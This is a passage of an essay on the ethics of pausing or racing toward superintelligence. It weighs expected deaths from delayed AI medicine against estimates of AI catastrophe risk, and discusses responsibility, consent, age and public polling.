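These outcomes would delay cures by different amounts. If both states race, cures are not delayed. If both pause, cures may be delayed by the full length of the pause. If only the leader pauses, the delay is roughly the time its rival needs to catch up. Roussel and colleagues think a joint pause is becoming more plausible because politicians, researchers and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their paper has not been peer reviewed. Its main variables leave out the people who would die of disease during a joint pause, and including them would make racing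 look better to both states.

### Whether a pause would end

A one-year pause might delay AI by much more than a year. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on better computer chips in the long run and growing investment in the short run. Investment depends on momentum, and investors who lose confidence will be hard to win back. A pause therefore "probably equals an AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse, and only the slow improvement of chips would drive progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and thinks now may be our best chance to build it.

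Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that paused AI development would not restart for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case he can never get warm again. She says people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters claim. The opposite view seems so strange to her that she wonders whether she is missing something.

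She may be missing a mechanism that Bostrom describes in a footnote. A swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water stands at the edge and thinks "not today", then thinks the same thing the next day. People who control the launch of superintelligence might keep delaying in the same way without being irrational. They are usually neither very old nor very ill, so each of them might reasonably prefer to wait a few decades, and by then other people with their own reasons to wait will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about cases where a single dominant power or an international body controls the timing.

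Some past halts to technology were temporary, and others have lasted. In 1974 leading biologists called a halt to some kinds of genetic engineering. The work resumed after they agreed on safety precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year, and by 1982 diabetics could use insulin from genetically engineered bacteria. Many countries banned the cloning of human babies after Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep, and those bans remain. Colleagues, companies and patients were waiting for the results of genetic engineering, while hardly anybody was waiting for a cloned baby. Far more people are waiting for AI than ever waited for genetic engineering, which supports Grace's view.

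wolajacy's fear about investors is also weaker if companies can still sell existing models during a pause. They would lose the growth that investors are betting on but keep their customers. Even an AI winter would eventually end, as earlier ones did in the 1980s and 1990s, and chips would be better and cheaper by then.

But a pause doesn't have to last forever to be far more deadly than its supporters intended. Suppose a one-year pause has a 95 percent chance of ending on time and a 5 percent chance of lasting 30 years. Its expected length is

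0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.45 years

So a risk that Grace might fairly call low would more than double the expected delay. Supporters of a short pause therefore have a strong reason to decide in advance how it will end. In the Astral Codex Ten dialogue, the supporter suggests that America and China agree on "green lines", the methods of controlling AI they would need to see before winding down the pause.

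### A rough estimate

For a one-year slowdown, a simple estimate multiplies four numbers:

deaths in a year × share that AI medicine would avert × chance that it arrives when expected × chance that the slowdown delays it by a year

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. If each of the other three numbers is 50 percent, the answer is

62 million × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.75 million

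or about 8 million deaths. Nobody has measured any of the three, and 50 percent is only a way of admitting that. The table changes one of them at a time, then all three together.

| What changes | New value | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% for all three | 7.75 million |
| AI medicine averts few deaths | 5% of deaths | 0.8 million |
| AI medicine ends ageing too | 90% of deaths | 14 million |
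| AI medicine is unlikely to arrive when expected | 10% chance | 1.6 million |
| AI medicine is likely to arrive when expected | 80% chance | 12.4 million |
| One company slows and its rivals carry on | 5% chance of a year's delay | 0.8 million |
| A worldwide ban covers medical tools too | 90% chance of a year's delay | 14 million |
| All three at the lower value | 5%, 10% and 5% | 15,500 |
| All three at the higher value | 90%, 80% and 90% | 40 million |

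The highest estimate is about 2,600 times the lowest, and a reasonable person could hold the beliefs behind either one. Anyone who says that a slowdown would kill millions, or hardly anyone, is assuming values for these three numbers and should state them.

The estimate also assumes that the three numbers are independent, but they probably aren't. An AI that could end ageing would probably be one of the most capable systems, which a slowdown is most likely to delay. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, AI medicine averts 10 percent of deaths and the slowdown has a 10 percent chance of delaying it. In the other, both numbers are 90 percent. Each number still averages 50 percent, but their product averages 41 percent instead of 25, which raises the estimate from 7.75 million deaths to 12.7 million.

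Using the chance that AI medicine arrives on schedule also understates the accelerationist's case. If a cure expected in 2035 comes in 2045 instead, a slowdown can still delay it by a year, and more people will be dying each year by then. The estimate should use the chance that AI produces the cure before somebody finds it by other means. That chance is higher than the chance of meeting a particular date, though it falls the later AI's cure would arrive, because ordinary research has more time to find one first.

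The estimate leaves out the danger that the pause doesn't end. If that risk raises the pause's expected length to 2.45 years, the estimate rises from 7.75 million deaths to about 19 million. But companies might catch up quickly afterwards, since chips would have improved in the meantime, so a one-year pause might delay AI by only six months. That would halve the number of deaths, though Bostrom warns that such a rush would make AI more dangerous.

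### Responsibility for an uncertain number of deaths

The figure of 8 million expected deaths is an average over all possible outcomes, not a prediction that 8 million people will die. If we take the 50 percent share as given, the estimate amounts to a one in four chance that the slowdown causes 31 million deaths and a three in four chance that it causes none. On this estimate, the slowdown probably won't cause any deaths, but that is a poor defence of it.

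Suppose a chemist tells a factory manager that dumping waste in the river has a one in four chance of fatally poisoning all 4,000 people in the town downstream. The manager dumps it to save money, and by luck nobody falls ill. We would still call him reckless, because dumping the waste was wrong when he did it. His uncertainty matters, since certain poisoning would be worse and a one in a million chance might be acceptable. But a one in four chance of killing 4,000 people still means 1,000 expected deaths, and saving money is not a good enough reason to risk that many.

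People who want a slowdown therefore have to count these deaths at roughly their expected number, even though they are uncertain, and have a reason good enough to outweigh them. The reason doesn't have to be as strong as it would if the deaths were certain. If only people now alive count, a slowdown expected to cause 7.75 million deaths would have to reduce extinction risk by about a tenth of a percentage point to make up for them. If a year's delay caused every death it could, the reduction would have to be 0.8 points, so uncertainty about medicine makes the required reduction about eight times smaller.

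A more radical argument is that nobody can be blamed for consequences, because nobody knows what they are. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Suppose a woman stops to help a lost tourist and so misses her bus. She meets a different man, has different children, and in 300 years millions of people exist who otherwise wouldn't, some of whom might start or prevent wars. Almost everything we do has effects like these, and over time they are probably much larger than the effects we can foresee. A year's change in the pace of AI would affect who meets whom all over the world. If an act is right only when its total consequences are best, we seem to have no idea whether anything we do is right, including slowing AI.

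The usual reply is that effects we know nothing about should cancel out when we decide what to do. As far as the woman can tell, the lost tourist is as likely to prevent a war as to cause one, so she has the same reason to help him as before. Accepting the argument would also excuse far too much, since the factory manager could defend himself by saying that some descendant of the people in the town might have been a tyrant. If he can foresee that people may be poisoned, he is responsible for taking that risk, regardless of what happens in 300 years.

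Slowing AI presents a harder kind of cluelessness than a tourist's unknown descendants do, because we have specific reasons to expect many of its possible effects and specific reasons to expect their opposites. A slowdown might give researchers time to make AI safe, or hand the lead to a less careful country. It might prevent a war over superintelligence, or start one when one side accuses the other of cheating. These effects don't cancel out, because nothing makes them equally likely or equally bad. Two careful people could study the same evidence and reach different totals, one in favour of a slowdown and one against, without either making a mistake the other could point to.

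Some would say we should still act on our best estimate, since refusing to choose is also a choice. Others think either choice is permissible when the evidence is this unclear. A third response is to rely on effects that are easier to foresee, such as the deaths that follow when a hospital loses a tool it already uses. None of these responses makes the charge of murder more plausible. Everyone can see that the risk isn't worth taking in a case like the factory manager's, but not in the case of a slowdown.

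Even someone who can't tell whether a slowdown would save lives overall can often tell which version would cause fewer deaths. A pause that exempts medical tools, sets conditions for restarting and includes a regular review would probably cause fewer deaths than one without these protections, for much the same gain in safety. A legislator who leaves them out because she never thought about patients can't use the uncertainty as an excuse, since she didn't need to know the total number of deaths to know that she could reduce it.

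## Whether the same test condemns those who put everyone at risk

If a senator who slows AI is responsible for deaths she failed to prevent, as Andreessen's accusation implies, then an executive who speeds it up is responsible for deaths he risks causing. On most views, causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made a similar charge when he wrote that the two leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

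### The price of haste

One percentage point of catastrophe probability amounts to 83 million expected deaths, more than a year's deaths from all causes. To prevent as many expected deaths as it leads to, a year's delay has to lower that probability by 0.77 points if it leads to every death that year, and by 0.09 points if it leads to 7.75 million, the rough estimate for a one-year slowdown.

The same arithmetic limits how much risk people can justify adding by hurrying. Reaching superintelligence a day sooner could save at most about 174,300 people, and only if it ended all death immediately. If hurrying raised the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 48,000, it would be expected to kill more people than it saved. On the rough estimate, the limit is about 1 in 390,000. Nobody can measure changes that small, so a company that skips a day of safety tests to beat a rival can't know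 that it has stayed within the limit.

These sums give equal weight to causing a death and failing to prevent one. If each caused death counts for two, a year's delay has to lower the probability by only 0.38 points, and if it counts for ten, by less than 0.08. A company whose AI killed people would have a weaker claim not to have caused the deaths than the man who supplied a drug in the 2007 case. He escaped a manslaughter conviction because the user was an informed adult who made his own choice, and the company couldn't say that of its AI or of the people who died. If a terrorist used the company's model to make a weapon, the company would look more like a careless gun dealer, and a government that had failed to regulate it would have let the deaths happen.

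"Murder" is no more accurate a charge against these companies than against a senator. A 10 percent chance of disaster is far below the virtual certainty that English courts require when a defendant wasn't aiming at death or serious injury. American law on extreme recklessness comes closer to covering the companies, but the reason for taking the risk matters under that law, and curing cancer is a better reason than most.

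Recklessness also requires awareness of the danger. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that the heads of the leading companies can't plead ignorance. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke repeatedly in 2023 of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case, and he and Amodei signed a statement that year about the risk of extinction. An accelerationist who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible has a better excuse, as does Pierson, who doubts that a slowdown would cost many cancer patients their lives. Amodei has neither excuse, because he expects AI to cure most diseases and also fears that it may end in catastrophe. Whatever pace he chooses, he knows that people may die as a result.

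### How likely a catastrophe is

Researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone range from close to zero to near certainty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several of them after Coxon's resignation. The figures for Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes a post giving the estimate of Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values.

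| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom", no date |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Extinction, no date |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", no date |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | "Doom", no date |
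| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | No figure | "A lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust |

These people aren't all estimating the same thing. Axios notes that some use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". In September 2026, however, he told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

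AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much larger group of researchers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the group's latest survey, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It analysed answers from 1,580 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median in the 2023 survey was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent.

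Only about one in ten of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied, and those at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the previous survey because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Estimates depend heavily on who answers, and people who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent before it began.

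Even a perfect estimate of the total risk wouldn't settle whether to slow down, because that depends on how much slowing down would change the risk. If two people both put the risk at 10 percent, the one who thinks a year's delay would cut it to 8 percent should want the delay, and the one who thinks it would stay at 10 should oppose it. Williams's figure comes closest to what is needed because it is conditional on there being no slowdown, but it has to be compared with the risk if there is one.

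At the top of the table, where AI is assumed to be 99.99 percent likely to kill everyone whenever it arrives, delay is worthwhile even if it makes AI no safer, because people get to live through the extra years.

### What accelerationists can reply

Andreessen would say that the risk is close to zero. To rule out every one-year slowdown on the rough estimate, he would need to show that the total risk is below about one in a thousand. LeCun's comparison doesn't show this, since many people put the chance of nuclear war well above one in a thousand.

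In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and that without this the predictions of doom resemble religious arguments. This is a fair reason to distrust precise percentages, but being hard to test doesn't make a claim improbable. The objection also applies to the forecast that superintelligence will end ageing.

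Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks an AI that tried to make a deadly virus would probably fail because every step has to go right. Otherwise, he says, "drug design would be very easy". This is a problem for accelerationists, because if biology is too difficult for an AI to make a working virus, it may also be too difficult for an AI to cure most diseases in ten years.

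A better reply is that AI could make other disasters less likely. Bostrom expects a superintelligence with good goals to help governments avoid war and defend against new biological weapons. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI for similar reasons. Aaronson calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter".

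Suppose dangers other than AI have a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone in any given year (an invented figure) and that superintelligence would remove them. A year's delay would then add 8.3 million expected deaths, roughly doubling the estimate of 7.75 million. To offset these deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.19 percentage points instead of 0.09. That difference matters, but it isn't large enough to settle the question for anyone who takes the estimates in the table seriously.

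Häggström also warns against applying the Faust parameter to one product at a time. If each new model had a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

The strongest objection to a slowdown is that it might not reduce the risk at all. Bostrom suggests that a pause that came too early would look pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. Badly written rules could also keep safety researchers busy with paperwork. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that rushing through regulation would mean losing the race to China. If a slowdown doesn't make AI safer, its supporters can't justify the deaths from disease that faster AI might have prevented.

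But this reply concerns the people who want a slowdown and does little to defend the companies that create the danger. Vice President JD Vance told those companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Häggström says that "If we don't do it, someone else will" explains why they carry on but doesn't excuse them. The assassin in Woollard's example couldn't use that excuse either, though his colleague would have fired if he hadn't.

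A company can say instead that it is more careful than its rivals, so it lowers the risk by taking part. This could be true, but Häggström notes that distrust of DeepMind was one reason for founding OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI motivated the founding of Anthropic and then Musk's xAI. Each founder may have been right about the others, but the result was four competing companies instead of one.

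### The taxi driver and the surgeon

Häggström begins his paper by imagining you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that would kill everyone in the car. Häggström assumes you would refuse.

He then compares the driver with Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025. Nobody can reliably estimate the risk of releasing such a model, far more is at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, hadn't asked the people he might endanger. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen Altman's duty to hold back. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't justify the release, just as a safe landing wouldn't have justified the driver's jump.

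The higher stakes probably don't count only against Altman, because the possible benefits are greater too. A passenger with 40 years left to live who agrees to the jump gives up an average of 1 percent of that time, or 146 days, to save five minutes. An accelerationist would say that our taxi is taking a bleeding passenger to the hospital. If superintelligence would end all death, a 1 percent risk of catastrophe is only slightly worse than waiting a year for the average person, whose chance of dying this year is 0.77 percent.

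Bostrom's comparison makes the benefit much larger. His patient has advanced heart disease and can expect to live only a few more months. A bypass operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he will have many more years in better health. Bostrom prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette, which critics of AI companies often use. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, has described the current path as "playing Russian roulette with humanity". A healthy man who plays roulette risks his life for nothing, while Bostrom's patient will soon die without the operation. Bostrom is right that people who wait for AI are not safe in the meantime.

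But his patient is one man deciding about his own body, while humanity includes an 88-year-old woman with heart failure and her healthy six-year-old granddaughter. A closer comparison is a surgeon whose operation works only if he performs it on everybody in the hospital at once, including visitors and newborns. If it fails, they all die. Some patients beg him to start, and some visitors refuse. Most people would say he must not start, even if the operation would raise the average life expectancy of the people in the building.

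Doctors normally need the consent of each patient, but Häggström accepts that this rule can't simply be extended to AI. If every person on Earth could veto a project that put them at risk, hardly any large projects could go ahead. Under any weaker rule, some people bear risks they have refused. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that such a rule shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue that voters understood.

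Häggström went further in 2026 in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper. He says that the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" is the least that companies should obtain before building superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He expects Bostrom to answer that he was calculating life expectancy, not recommending a launch. Häggström thinks this defence is evasive, because Bostrom chose which question to study and policymakers may take his conclusions literally.

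No institution could hold a worldwide vote of this kind, and many governments wouldn't let their citizens vote freely. Even in a perfect vote, if 60 percent of people accepted a 10 percent risk of extinction, they would be accepting it for the other 40 percent. A majority vote can make a decision legitimate, such as a tax increase, but the majority can't consent for the people it outvotes.

The developers of the atomic bomb faced a similar choice and made it without asking the people at risk. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Colleagues who studied the danger thought it very unlikely, but their report, which came after the first test in July 1945, called further work "highly desirable". The people in charge did not know at the time, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

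### Why age divides people

The people who refuse the gamble may be judging their own interests correctly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent today and a year of safety work would lower it to 18 percent. If superintelligence arrives now, everyone has an 80 percent chance of surviving it. If it arrives a year later, the chance is 82 percent, but only for those who live through the year.

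| Person | Chance of dying during the year | Survives if AI comes now | Survives if AI comes in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 80% | 81.9% |
| Frail 85-year-old | 10% | 80% | 73.8% |

People do better by hurrying if their chance of dying within the year is above 2.4 percent, a level people in rich countries usually reach in their seventies. That includes the 85-year-old and a 40-year-old with advanced cancer, but the 20-year-old does better by waiting.

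Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose if AI kills everyone and more to gain if it brings abundance. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks their people still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. He argues that if governments ought to give extra weight to the worst off, superintelligence should come sooner. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the benefits would reach the poor promptly, and covid vaccines did not. Mosquito nets and other aid can also help the poor without risking human extinction.

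People don't always want what would most lengthen their own lives. Pierson wants AI to slow down despite being at high risk of cancer. Häggström, who is 58, cares about future generations and thinks most people's wishes are much broader than Bostrom's calculation allows. He suspects that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 20 percent or even 1 percent.

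### What people say about the pace of AI

In 2025 Häggström cited polls as evidence that a "silent majority" in the West wanted to slow the race to superintelligence. In a YouGov poll that October, 53 percent of American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). But that question was about danger, not speed, and most of those who had used chatbots found them helpful.

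More recent polls have asked about speed directly. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about a bill that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 percent supported it, including 63 percent of Republicans, and 25 percent opposed it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published later that month, summarised its own poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

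Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 45.1 and 50.8 percent in each country wanted to pause work on more powerful systems, and between 30.6 and 39.8 percent wanted it to continue for its benefits. Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie* that support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. Americans who voted for Trump were almost evenly split, with 44 percent for a pause and 40 percent against.

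None of the six countries polled (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States) had a majority for carrying on, so Häggström can fairly say that the companies lack the consent he asks for. But hardly any of them had a majority for a pause either. The six also contain less than a tenth of the world's people, and a poll in India or Nigeria might come out differently.

AI researchers are no more united than the public. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 percent said faster progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent said slower, and 29 percent chose the current pace. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5 to 9 percent after 2023. Since half of the respondents put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, some of them must think that slowing down is the wrong way to reduce it, or that the benefits are worth the danger.

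These polls also leave out Andreessen's concern, the deaths that faster AI might prevent. Someone who supports a pause because AI seems frightening might change her mind if told that it could delay her mother's treatment, and an opponent might change his if told that researchers at the AI companies put the chance of extinction above 10 percent.

### Gambles that improve everyone's prospects

Some risks seem acceptable even when nobody has consented. Suppose that for every million children who get it, a vaccine kills one and saves a thousand. It improves every child's chance of growing up, so a doctor can tell the parents of the child who dies that it was the best choice for their child too. Foot's judge could not say this to the innocent man he framed, because the judge made that man's prospects worse to help others. If superintelligence is like the vaccine, perhaps companies may build it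 without our consent, since each of us stands to gain.

Whether each of us stands to gain depends on the alternative. On Bostrom's assumptions, an immediate launch improves everyone's life expectancy compared with never building superintelligence. Even a newborn with 73 years ahead of her would gain on average unless the risk were above about 95 percent. But an immediate launch makes the 20-year-old's prospects worse than waiting a year would. It improves the prospects of the old partly at the expense of the young, so the excuse that works for the vaccine doesn't apply when waiting would make AI safer.

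The excuse is also much weaker if AI does less for medicine. Suppose it would add 20 years to every life. A newborn would gain on average only if the risk of death were below about 21 percent, while an 85-year-old woman with six years left would gain at any risk below about 77 percent. At a risk of 30 percent, the launch would raise the woman's life expectancy but lower the newborn's.

Even if everyone's prospects did improve, Häggström says it would be paternalism to impose superintelligence on people who would reject it. An adult may refuse an operation that would probably save her life, and doctors have to respect her decision, whether she cares about something other than living as long as possible or is just afraid. Forcing the operation on her for her own good would also be paternalism.

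The accelerationist can reply that we don't give people a veto over every shared risk. It would be absurd to ground every plane because one person objected, and a town may build a dam although some residents downstream oppose it. This is the strongest argument against a universal right to refuse, and Häggström accepts it. But governments usually impose such risks under rules that give objectors some protection. Residents can move away, sue the builders, claim compensation if the dam leaks or vote out the council that approved it. Nobody could do any of these things after an AI had killed everyone. That is a reason to demand a much lower risk from AI than from a dam, and to require that the people who impose it have some authority from the public.

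### The dying didn't consent to wait

A man with a year to live can make the same complaint about a slowdown. Nobody asked him whether he would accept a delay that might deprive him of a cure. If a majority of healthy people votes for a pause, it decides about his life just as the majority in Häggström's worldwide vote would decide about other people's. A later parliament can end the pause, but that won't help him if he has already died.

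If everyone could veto decisions that might lead to their own death, someone whom faster AI might save could veto the pause, and a 20-year-old whom the launch might kill could veto the launch. The rule would forbid both, though one of them has to happen. So universal consent can't decide the question by itself, and anyone who uses it to oppose launching has to explain why that objection counts for more than the objection to pausing.

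The usual explanation is that people need our consent to put us in danger, but they don't need it to refuse to endanger others for our sake. If the lifeguard can reach the girl only by driving her boat through the bathers, the lifeguard needs the bathers' consent, and the girl can't give it for them. The dying man can accept a 10 percent risk for himself but not for the six-year-old.

This explanation is weaker if the danger is very small. It also applies better to some ways of slowing AI than to others. A company that decides not to build a dangerous model needs nobody's consent, because it is only declining to risk other people's lives. A government that forbids everyone from building one is using force and ought to have the public's support.

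People who favor a slowdown can also support letting dying patients take risks that fall only on themselves. American law already allows some terminally ill patients to try drugs that the FDA hasn't approved. A dying man who tries an experimental drug designed by an existing AI endangers nobody else, so his consent is enough. A legislator who voted to pause superintelligence but made such treatments easier to get would deny him only a gamble that he has no right to take on other people's behalf.
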